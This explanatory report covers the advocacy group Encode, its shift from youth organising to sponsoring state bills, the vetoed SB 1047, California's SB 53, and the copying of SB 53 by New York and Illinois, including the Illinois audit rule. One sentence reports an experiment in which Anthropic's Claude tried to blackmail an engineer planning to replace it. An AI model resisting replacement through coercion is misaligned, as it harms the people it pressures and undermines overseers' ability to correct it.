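# Encode's strategy for AI safety law: youth advocacy, state bills and coalitions

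## Why did Encode begin with young people, and why did it move on?

Encode is an American advocacy group that campaigns for laws on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Sneha Revanur founded it as Encode Justice in July 2020, when she was a 15-year-old high school student in San Jose, California. For several years it was mainly a network of school and university students. By mid-2026 it had become a professional team of ten that backed state bills, built coalitions and lobbied Congress.

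Encode's original theory of change, meaning its account of how its actions would lead to the result it wanted, centred on young people. They would live with AI longer than anyone else, which Encode thought gave them a special claim to be heard. If enough of them organised, it expected lawmakers to listen and pass protective laws. Encode still wants those laws, but it has largely given up on this way of getting them.

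### A campaign against a bail algorithm

In November 2020 Californians voted on Proposition 25, which would have abolished cash bail, the money a defendant pays to stay out of jail before trial. Judges would instead have relied on risk-assessment software, which uses data such as age and arrest history to estimate the risk of releasing someone. Revanur had read an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which reported that one such program labelled Black defendants as likely future offenders at nearly twice the rate of white ones. Metz reported in *These high school students are fighting for ethical AI* (CNN Business, September 2021) that Revanur and 15 other teenagers, most of whom she knew from school, then held town halls, wrote opinion pieces, and phoned and texted voters. Metz also noted that American courts were not known to use AI in such software, so the group's first target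 was an algorithm in a broader sense.

Voters rejected the measure by 13 percentage points. The Christian Science Monitor's *'An uprising'* reported in 2021 that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Human Rights Watch also opposed it, so how much the students contributed is unknown. Revanur took the result as encouragement and kept the team together. The team turned to facial recognition in schools and police departments, and then to AI generally.

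### From unreliable systems to very capable ones

At that stage, Revanur feared that AI would not be good enough, and that courts and other institutions would hand decisions to biased or unreliable software because it was cheap and looked objective. In a 2026 interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, she said that friends had tried to persuade her to worry about more powerful systems and had mostly failed. Using ChatGPT, which came out during her first year at college, changed her mind. She had been, in her words, a "capabilities sceptic", but she came to think that society was badly underestimating what AI would be able to do.

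Two terms related to this second worry recur in Encode's later work. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and laws usually define it by the computing power used to train it. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI contributes to mass casualties or very large damage, through misuse or loss of human control. Each law sets its own threshold for the damage.

The group's focus shifted gradually. On its 2024 homepage, Encode Justice listed algorithmic bias, misinformation and job losses alongside the loss of human control, and called the choice between present and future harms a false one.

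### The generational argument

*AI 2030* (Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest statement of the youth strategy. Released in May 2024, it makes 22 demands of governments and companies, to be met by 2030. Its five authors were aged between 19 and 22, and its signatories included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher. Catastrophic risk is a smaller part of the platform than Encode's later work might suggest. Nine of the demands concern trust and human connection, such as labels on AI-generated content and a right to opt out of chatbots. Only three directly address the most powerful models: a global authority to set safety standards, an international research institute modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, and national rules that would track the training of large models, require evaluations and make negligent developers liable.

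Behind the demands lies an argument that the authors never set out in steps. Put together from the platform and from what Encode's leaders said elsewhere, it runs:

1. The young will live longest with the results of AI. Encode states this again and again. Adrian Klaits, then a high-school junior, told Metz in 2021 that his generation would be "dealing with this technology the longest", and *AI 2030* has young people with the most to gain and the most to lose.
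2. Other people take the decisions. Revanur said so outright in spring 2023, when she told The Williams Record, her college newspaper, that Congress was "very old, very out of touch with technology". In *AI 2030* the point is mostly implied, by a list of signatories that separates "Today's Leaders" from "Tomorrow's Leaders".
3. People who take decisions owe protection to those who must live with them. This is the moral hinge of the argument, and Encode leaves it implied. Revanur told the South China Morning Post that world leaders have "a particular duty to us" because her generation inherits the impacts. Why inheriting something creates a duty in the person who leaves it, she did not say.
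4. Delay is dangerous. Encode states this too. Sunny Gandhi, then its vice president of political affairs, wrote in Fortune (2024) that the most worrying capabilities were "years and months, not decades" away, and rejected advice to settle for incremental change. Revanur's precedent, in a 2023 profile in TIME, was social media, which lawmakers had taken far too long to regulate.

Therefore today's leaders owe the young guardrails, and owe them now.

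Most people would probably grant the unstated moral premise, at least in a weak form, since parents, trustees and governments all accept something like it. But the young also have more to gain from AI. *AI 2030* itself lists precision medicine and AI tutoring among the benefits, and Gandhi added cleaner energy. Someone with sixty years ahead would enjoy those benefits for sixty years, so a law that slowed them would hurt the young more than the old. A long future is a strong reason to care about getting AI right, but it does not by itself show how strict the rules should be. Encode has a partial answer, since it never asked for AI to stop; its slogan was "encode, not end code". A stronger reply would be that an older person who hopes for a medical breakthrough within ten years may reasonably accept more risk for the sake of speed than a teenager would, and that this difference matters if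 older people make the rules.

Gandhi's timetable creates a harder problem for the generational argument. A catastrophe within a few years, perhaps from an engineered pathogen or an AI system beyond human control, would threaten a 70-year-old legislator as well as a teenager. The teenager would lose more years of life, but both have ample reason to want protection, so arguing that the young will inherit the future adds little. The generational argument is much stronger for slower harms that particularly affect the young. Gandhi named deepfake pornography of teenage girls, pressure on entry-level jobs, and companion chatbots during formative years. Even for these slower harms, age is only one factor in who is affected. *AI 2030* predicts the worst labour-market effects in the Global South and perhaps among low-wage workers, whatever their age. The generational argument therefore suited the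 problems Encode started with better than the catastrophic risks it later focused on.

Encode's claim to represent young people was also open to question. *AI 2030* describes Encode Justice as a body of one thousand members under 25 that "represents millions of young people across the globe", but those millions had never chosen it. When Quach (2024), in *What Gen Z wants from AI policymakers*, asked how the group knew what young people thought, Revanur pointed to its classroom workshops, where presenters asked students how they used AI and how they felt about it. This was a sensible way to listen, but the students who attended were not a representative sample of the world's young people.

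### Chapters, classrooms and phone banks

The network grew quickly on social media. Metz reported about 250 volunteers in September 2021. The Williams Record reported 600 students in spring 2023, TIME reported 800 that September, and Encode Justice's homepage listed about 1,000 in 2024, in more than 50 chapters. Encode's *Our Chapters*, an undated page from after the group shortened its name, lists 1,300. These figures come from the organisation and are probably imprecise, because the reported number of countries fell from 40 in spring 2023 to 30 that September while membership rose by a third.

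Members gave classroom talks that, by Encode's count, had reached more than 20,000 students by 2024. On weekends they ran phone banks to lobby officials on particular bills, and in 2021 The Christian Science Monitor reported that they had met more than 20 elected officials. They also spoke at public hearings, including one in Minneapolis on facial recognition, which the city then banned its police from using. In Massachusetts, they joined the state's ACLU for a week of action against face scanning in schools.

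As an organisation run by teenagers, Encode attracted press attention easily. Politico called Revanur "the Greta Thunberg of AI", after the Swedish climate activist, and in July 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris invited her to a White House roundtable. But Revanur told the South China Morning Post that members also ran into "age bias" in how people saw their work. Schaupp, Petermann and Haab (2024) found that youth was similarly both an advantage and a disadvantage for Swiss climate strikers, who treated it as the core of their brand but felt that it made them less powerful.

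The North Carolina chapter is one example of the local work. Its leader, a student named Siri, described it in June 2024 to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group whose alliance of local organisations the chapter had joined. Its members were high-school and college students, most from around Research Triangle Park. They lobbied the Cary city council to adopt an ACLU model bill on police surveillance, with backing from a racial-justice group and a local security conference. They also pressed the state legislature for a bill on social media addiction and young people's data, ran a workshop on AI in policing, collected students' accounts of surveillance at school, and wrote a memo on state technology policy for legislators and the press.

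This is a lot for a group of students. But Siri describes campaigns and partners without mentioning any law that resulted, and none of the campaigns concerned frontier models. A city council can restrict police cameras but has little say over how a company in San Francisco tests its most powerful system, so local chapters became less able to help as Encode turned to that question.

### Does this kind of pressure work?

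Nobody has measured the effect of Encode's volunteers. Research on similar methods gives some idea of what to expect.

Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, ran a field experiment inside a real campaign, for a 2011 Michigan bill that required schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. They assigned state legislators at random either to a control group or to receive a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls. A consulting firm telephoned constituents, read them a short description of the bill and, if they agreed to support it, put them straight through to their legislator's office. Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. More calls brought no additional effect, and party, gender and the competitiveness of the district made no detectable difference. (Michigan has only 148 state legislators, so an experiment that divides them into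 four groups could easily miss a modest difference between 22 calls and 65.)

The random assignment makes this good evidence that calls can change votes. It applies best to obscure state bills and to callers who live in the district. Many of Encode's volunteers were too young to vote, and some worked from far away, including a student in Virginia who phoned Californians about Proposition 25. Bergan (2015) expected smaller effects on publicised and polarising issues, and AI safety became one in California during the fight over SB 1047, the frontier-model bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. If a couple of dozen calls produce most of the effect, a network of a thousand students has less of an advantage over a small, well-targeted campaign than its size suggests.

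Evidence specifically about young people comes from Germany. In *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting*, Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (2024) studied the school strikes of 2019. They combined the dates and places of nearly 4,000 protests with mobile-phone data on travel between counties to estimate how many people from each county had taken part. Where participation was one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between counties, the Green Party's vote share rose by an extra 0.76 percentage points, from an average of 15.4 per cent.

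Counties already shifting toward the Greens might have had both more protesters and more Green votes. To account for this, the researchers used rainfall on the day of the first global strike, since rain keeps people at home whatever their politics. The estimate fell to 0.43 points, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero, and a more standard version of the same test was not statistically significant. The causal claim is therefore plausible but not especially firm. In survey data on more than 76,000 people, protest was associated with a greater intention to switch to the Greens among respondents who lived with children, but with no change among the rest. This suggests that teenagers too young to vote persuaded their parents.

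Little of this transfers directly to Encode. An estimated 300,000 people marched in Germany on that first strike day alone, hundreds of times Encode's membership worldwide. German voters also had an established party to reward under proportional representation, while American voters have no AI safety party. Fabel and colleagues warn that the same protests might have achieved less elsewhere. The study does support the old intuition behind Encode Justice, that young people can influence adults who would not have changed by themselves, but it suggests that doing so takes a mass movement, which Encode never was.

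### Why Encode left the volunteer model

Revanur's 2026 explanation fits these findings fairly well. She told 80,000 Hours that building a network of unpaid high-school and college students was "really, really hard". She said, without giving figures, that Encode could get many people to call their member of Congress, but that the calls seldom led to the outcomes it wanted and the "cost-benefit analysis" no longer made sense.

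Her other reason was that people's views on AI are varied and often half-formed, so she could not credibly claim to be "the voice of the people". Encode now prefers to bring in groups that already have settled views, such as parents whose children came to harm through AI companions, and let them speak for themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the claim two years earlier to represent millions, and the later position is more defensible.

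The interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, put the case for the opposite choice. By 2026 the public was angry about AI and thought the technology companies were out of control, and an outside, grassroots campaign should do best in those conditions. The objection has some force because Encode tried its volunteer model mostly in years when few voters thought about AI, so disappointing results are weak evidence of what such a network could do now. Revanur called AI the fastest-growing issue in American politics, although she doubted that it would decide many votes in the 2026 midterms. But Bergan's caution that each call probably counts for less on a loud and divisive issue still applies. Much of the anger also concerns data centres and jobs, and an organisation that relied on it would have to follow its volunteers' priorities and do less of its own work on catastrophic risk. Encode's choice looks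 reasonable for a group of ten people, but whether somebody else should build a mass movement remains an open question.

Encode changed gradually, as its leaders grew older and stayed in their jobs. Kashyap Rajesh, who coordinated chapters as a high-school sophomore in 2021, was still on its staff page in early 2026, by then as a Cornell student and director of public education. A few months later the team page no longer listed that post, and seven of the ten people on it worked in Washington. In 2023 Revanur told The Williams Record that the group should stay in the hands of "a true young person" and pass to a younger leader soon, but she is still its president.

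Its language changed as well. *AI 2030* speaks as "our generation" and asks world leaders to ensure that this generation "inherits a livable future". On its 2026 website, Encode calls itself "a small advocacy team" that fights "to make AI work for the American people", and describes its outlook as "pro-human pro-AI". Its stated constituency is now the American public rather than the world's youth, and a list of legislative wins has replaced the 22 demands. Young people now appear as potential victims rather than advocates, in a sentence warning that, if things go badly, AI could enable bioweapons, hurt children, erode liberty and escape human control.

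## Why does Encode work through state bills, and what changed after the SB 1047 veto?

Encode works through the states mainly because it expected them to act sooner than Congress. *Our values and priorities*, a page on Encode's 2026 website, calls states responsive and nimble, and describes its California work as a bet against the common view that policy would move too slowly to matter. Another reason is that many AI companies are in California, which has 32 of the world's top 50, according to *Charting the Future of AI Governance*, a briefing by the law firm Mintz. A California law directly reaches much of the industry, and Encode hoped that success there would have a "flywheel effect" on legislation elsewhere.

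Revanur gave 80,000 Hours another reason for passing state laws: the state would gain officials who know the subject and could step in quickly if Washington did nothing. She valued this more than the immediate effect of requiring safety plans, which she conceded is small because many of the companies already write them. The benefit depends on whom the states hire. Revanur said that states have less expertise than the federal government and less experience protecting the companies' secrets, so Encode has started to work on how California and New York staff and fund their new laws.

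Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress argued in 2024 that AI safety rules were a federal matter and that it was too early to write them. Nathan Calvin, now Encode's general counsel, replied in an August 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours that California had already legislated on data privacy and green energy while Congress stalled.

### How a sponsor gets into the room

In California, an outside organisation can formally sponsor a bill, which means it helps draft the text and negotiate changes. The legislator who introduces the bill is its author and has the final say. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that sponsorship gave Encode an inside role that advocacy groups rarely get in other states.

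SB 1047 was the first frontier-model bill that Encode sponsored. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published a bill stating his intentions, then looked for organisations to help turn it into detailed legislation. He found three sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, where Calvin then worked. Calvin said that the sponsors filled in the technical detail, but that Wiener was also "deeply in the details".

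Encode seems to have contributed more to the campaign for the bill than to its text. The Stanford Daily's *Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill* (2024) reported that Wiener had invited the group to help build enough support to get the bill to the governor's desk. The blog Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, credits Economic Security with the idea of CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, and supposes that the Center for AI Safety provided the technical expertise.

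### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. When Calvin gave his interview, no model was that expensive. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that their models did not cause or enable a "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They would also have had to write a safety and security plan before training, test the model, protect it against theft, keep the ability to shut down every copy under their control, and hire an outside auditor each year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

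Calvin called this "remarkably modest". The bill had no licensing system, no government testing and no strict liability, which would have made a company pay for harm even if it had been careful. Wiener also softened the bill by dropping a plan for a new regulator, partly at the request of the AI company Anthropic and partly because California was short of money.

Opposition to the bill grew anyway, including from OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, objected that a "kill switch" would keep students and researchers from working with openly released models. Calvin replied that the shutdown requirement did not apply to open models. He thought many opponents were less worried about the bill's text than about other states following if California regulated models at all.

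The bill's supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the service workers' union SEIU and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Encode's most visible contribution was helping to coordinate a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom from 120 celebrities, including Mark Ruffalo and Shonda Rhimes. Revanur said the message was that Newsom's legacy as a progressive leader required him to sign the bill. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted in Astral Codex Ten, credited Encode with recruiting more than a hundred SAG-AFTRA members, but complained that some of them dismissed catastrophic risk and just disliked AI. Allies who join for other reasons strengthen a campaign, but they also make it easier for opponents to describe a narrow safety bill as an attack on the technology.

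The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Californians favoured it by 62 per cent to 25 in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom wrote that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large one. He wanted rules based on an empirical study of where AI was heading. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and said that a California-only approach might well be justified.

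Wiener replied in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that the governor was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The law Newsom signed a year later suggests that the first complaint mattered more, because it drops SB 1047's strict standards. It also does even less about small, dangerous models, since it uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and reserves its main duties for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue.

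### What SB 53 kept and what it lost

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, led by Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes, to study how California should regulate frontier models. Their final report, in June 2025, favoured transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. In July, Wiener expanded a new bill, SB 53, to put much of this into law. Encode (2025) welcomed the "trust-but-verify" approach and sponsored the bill with Economic Security California Action and a newer group, the Secure AI Project. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

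The table compares the two bills. It draws mainly on *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for its last hearing on the bill.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | A plan that takes reasonable care to prevent critical harm; no release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | A published framework that the developer writes and must then follow |
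| Third-party audit | Every year | None, though the framework must describe any use of outside assessors |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Liability | The attorney general could seek damages for harm | Penalties for breaking the law's own rules, but no new liability for harm |
| Internal deployment | Safety duties from before training | The framework must cover it, and the state receives confidential risk summaries, normally every three months |
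| Whistleblowers | Employees could report non-compliance to the state | Protection for staff who handle safety risks; large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the computing cost of training, then 30 per cent for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evades control. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must alert the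 authorities within 24 hours.

SB 1047 and SB 53 differ most in the standard that a company has to meet. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, which a court would have had to judge. SB 53 mostly requires them to do what they said they would do. Fortune (2026) reported an early test in February 2026, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only to models capable of long-range autonomy, which its tests had not found in this one, although it also said that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. Calvin, by then at Encode, publicly disputed OpenAI's reading of the framework, which the company had written itself.

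Many of the cuts to SB 53 came late, after an earlier version had cleared the same Assembly committee by 10 votes to 0. Amendments on 5 September 2025 responded to industry objections by removing independent audits that would have begun in 2030, excluding contractors from the whistleblower protections, and making the assessments of internal use confidential instead of public. They also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first offence would have been at least $10 million, a tenth of the cost of the cheapest model the bill covered. A $1 million fine is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to SB 53's full duties. Trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, still called it excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

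The loss of liability matters somewhat less than it appears. As Calvin pointed out in the SB 1047 debate, ordinary negligence law already requires everyone to take reasonable care, with no exception for harm done by software. The loss of audits is more serious, because without them the state depends largely on the company's own reports and on employees willing to speak up.

### Asking first for what companies already do

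Revanur described the revised method to 80,000 Hours as a pipeline in which Encode finds a safety practice that a few of the leading companies have adopted voluntarily, gets a state to require it of all of them, and keeps more demanding duties for later. She thought that asking for too much too soon could set a cause back, and that SB 1047 may have done so. She said the word "liability" alone had seemed politically toxic.

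Calvin had already described SB 1047 as a way to turn voluntary promises into law. After the veto, Encode kept that aim but gave up, for the time being, most of what the companies had not already offered, which made allies easier to find. Anthropic backed SB 53 partly because the bill would formalise what it and several rivals were already doing. It also made a good argument for passing a law that looks redundant at first, warning that without a legal requirement, competition might push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

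The weakness of this method is that the industry's existing practice becomes the standard. In 2024 Calvin complained that technology executives who ask for regulation usually want the state to impose their current practices on everyone else and let them certify their own compliance. With its audits removed, SB 53 comes close to this, though its fines, incident reports and whistleblower rules give it some force. Revanur answered that a modest law need not limit later ones, and Encode went on to seek audits in Illinois.

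Revanur expected that support for tougher duties might come only after a "warning shot", perhaps a disruptive cyberattack, though she hoped it could grow without one. Calvin had argued for SB 1047 on the grounds that laws written after a catastrophe would be cruder than laws written before it. If Encode is right that dangerous capabilities could arrive within a few years, there may not be time to add tougher duties in many steps.

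### Did SB 1047 make SB 53 possible?

Revanur argues that SB 1047 helped the second campaign succeed. It got legislators used to the idea of regulating frontier models, gave Encode a coalition and a working relationship with Wiener's office, and led Newsom to appoint his experts. She acknowledges that Sacramento was already anxious about newer reasoning models, and that the second campaign was not an "against-all-odds victory".

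The expert report supports her view of the bill, though it is often the first rival explanation, because Newsom set up the group in response to SB 1047 and would have had little reason to do so without it. Alarm at newer models is a better rival explanation, because it would have grown whatever happened to SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited OpenAI's o3 model, which outdid human experts on some tests, and an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail an engineer who planned to replace it, both from 2025. SB 53's weaker text must have helped too. Mintz noted that no leading AI company publicly opposed it, whereas three had fought SB 1047. Most likely, SB 1047 brought the subject to the governor's attention, and SB 53 was signed because it demanded less.

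Encode's share of the credit is harder to establish, because a bill has an author and several sponsors. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) named Encode among the leaders of a multi-year campaign, but both groups sponsored the bill. Reports of Encode's work in Hollywood are more independent, and one comes from a critic, but they concern SB 1047, which was vetoed.

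Encode's most specific claim is about internal deployment, meaning a company's use of a model within the company. Revanur said that SB 53 covers it primarily because Encode negotiated hard against industry lobbyists who wanted it out. This is Encode's own account, though parts of the public record are consistent with it. Trade groups were still objecting to the quarterly summaries in September, and the provision survived a round of amendments that removed much else. But the governor's experts had also called for oversight of internal testing, so Encode was not the provision's only supporter, and the surviving version keeps the assessments from the public.

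Seve Christian, who could judge these claims well, now works for Encode. Encode's staff profile, *Seve Christian*, says that Christian was the lead legislative staffer for SB 53 before becoming Encode's director of California policy. Christian had been Wiener's legislative director, and Calvin came to Encode from a fellow sponsor. Such hires give a small group a lot of practical knowledge. They also resemble the movement between legislatures and lobbying firms that people criticise when industry does the hiring, and they leave fewer informed outsiders to say what Encode contributed.

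### The OpenAI subpoena

While Encode was negotiating SB 53, it also opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure from a non-profit into a for-profit company. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had sued to stop the restructuring, and in December 2024 Encode asked to file an amicus brief, a statement from an outsider to the case. In its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), Encode backed only the part of Musk's request that concerned the restructuring. It argued that the non-profit board could put public safety first, whereas a for-profit company would have to weigh safety against investors' interests. It also pointed to OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival and help it instead if that was the safest course. The judge refused to block the restructuring at that stage but offered an early trial because of the public interest involved, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To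 Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding documents, and Encode received one too. Calvin said nothing about the full scope of OpenAI's demands until 10 October, after Newsom had signed SB 53, because he did not want a quarrel with the company to distract from the bill. He then accused OpenAI of using its fight with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. Encode had three full-time employees at the time (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). It said that Musk had never funded it, and refused to hand over any documents.

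Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had quickly taken Musk's side without fully disclosing who paid for its work, and that OpenAI was entitled to ask whether a competitor was behind it. He said subpoenas were routine and the process server had called ahead. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but the company had written to Newsom asking the state to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. Kwon called this harmonisation, but Calvin thought it would have gutted the law. The final text allows the state to accept federal rules in place of its own only if they are at least as strict.

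Kwon also published the nine requests, which the blogger Zvi reproduced in *OpenAI #15* with commentary very hostile to OpenAI. Several do concern Musk. The seventh demands "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", and mentions Musk only as one example of what this includes. Kwon said that lawyers ask for everything and then negotiate. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later campaigned against the restructuring, answered that companies very rarely subpoena a group for filing an amicus brief, and that Encode's brief had included information about its funding. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven non-profits that had received subpoenas, and Page named three that had filed nothing in the case. OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk, who was suing it, but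 that does not explain why it needed Encode's private messages about a bill. The subpoena could have come from careless lawyers or from a deliberate plan to intimidate, and no public evidence settles which.

Encode's response was mild. Revanur had already said, in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, that Encode respected OpenAI and wanted its mission to succeed. After the dispute became public, Encode criticised OpenAI's conduct in a statement, but accepted that its worries about collusion were reasonable and said the company received more than its fair share of criticism. When the 80,000 Hours interviewer suggested that this looked like appeasement, Revanur replied that Encode would meet OpenAI's lobbyists over every state bill it worked on and needed to be able to talk to them. She felt vindicated because OpenAI later supported the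 Illinois bill, which included third-party audits, though she credited much of that support to pressure from the company's own employees.

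## Do AI safety laws spread from state to state?

Encode thinks AI safety laws do spread from state to state, and get stronger as they spread. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that a state has a "second-mover advantage" once another has acted. A governor can see that a counterpart won credit for signing an AI law. Legislators can see that others withstood the industry's lobbying, and they can start from a text that another state has already fought over. She thought California's SB 53 had made Encode's job easier in New York and Illinois. She cites the Illinois audits as evidence that a modest law need not limit later ones.

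New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 suggest that tested bill text is easy to copy. It is less clear whether copying makes laws stronger, because New York's final law was weaker than the version its legislature had passed.

### How New York came to adopt California's text

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, a month before Wiener expanded SB 53 in California. Like SB 1047, the New York bill would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). It carried fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

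On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Gounardes and Bores (2025), the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, argued in their statement *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* that California had proved such safeguards possible. Governor Kathy Hochul instead proposed replacing the RAISE Act's text with language almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She signed the act on 19 December 2025, and amendments in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

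New York's law is still stricter than California's in some ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and large developers must register with a new state office. Without California's milder law as a model, Hochul might have vetoed the original bill, or she might have signed something tougher than the final version. Encode's theory leaves out the second possibility, that an existing law can give a cautious governor a reason to ask for less.

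Encode says it "helped pass" the RAISE Act, and Revanur credits the leadership of Gounardes and Bores. It is hard to say how much Encode contributed, because the claim comes from Encode itself.

### What Illinois added

Illinois went from a first AI amendment to a signed law in just eight weeks. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed that amendment to a dormant bill on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 six days later. Eleven Republicans had signed on as sponsors by the end of the month. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July.

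A borrowed text probably explains much of this speed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison, found that all three states use the same computing and revenue thresholds and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. The main differences are these:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
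| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Third-party audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblowers | Protection and an anonymous internal channel | No provisions | Protection, an anonymous internal channel and use of a state hotline |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | Already in force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |

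### The audit requirement, bill by bill

Third-party audit requirements are the best test of Encode's claim because lawmakers proposed them repeatedly before any state enacted one. In these audits, an independent body checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework and the law.

Within five months of Newsom's veto of SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits, a similar bill was introduced in Illinois. Representative Daniel Didech introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025) in February 2025. It also required yearly audits and applied to developers of models that cost at least $100 million to train, a figure SB 1047 had also used. Didech, who later became SB 315's sponsor in the House, therefore wanted audits well before SB 53 became law, and the vetoed SB 1047 may have influenced him as much as SB 53 did.

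California cut audits from SB 53 in September 2025, and New York also dropped them from the RAISE Act. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that New York initially passed an audit requirement but removed it after months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence.

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, brought back audits. Section 10 requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents,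 but may require that the documents be read on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

This audit checks whether a company keeps its promises, not whether the promises are good enough. The NYU centre supports the law but warns that some existing frameworks are too vague to audit, with phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which a company can hardly violate. Didech's 2025 bill partly addressed this by requiring auditors to report any passage too unclear for them to judge compliance. SB 315 has no such requirement, although its auditors may recommend improvements.

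Trade groups made a different objection, that nobody had yet agreed how to do these audits. Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, quoted a representative of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, who said that private firms would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Didech replied that small specialist firms and the big accounting firms could do the work. The delay to 2028 gives these firms time to prepare, but federally ordered audits may come sooner. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported that a White House body called the SI Force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

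### Why did the audits survive in Illinois?

Encode's own pressure is the weakest of the likely explanations. It failed to keep the audits in the California bill, where it was a formal sponsor with a seat in the negotiations, yet they survived in Illinois, where it had no such formal role. In a report on the Illinois bill's passage, Schweikert names another non-profit, the Secure AI Project, as a supporter of audits and says that later amendments addressed concerns from that group, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency, but does not mention Encode. Encode says that it helped to pass the bill and that its people stood beside Pritzker when he signed it. Their invitation to the signing suggests that the governor's office valued Encode's help, but doesn't show what that help was.

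The companies' position had changed more, mainly because OpenAI, which had opposed third-party audits in 2025, now endorsed the requirement. Anthropic endorsed it too, but it had already backed SB 53. Trade groups such as NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress still fought the requirement, but it is hard to tell legislators that a rule is unworkable when two of the leading companies it covers have endorsed it.

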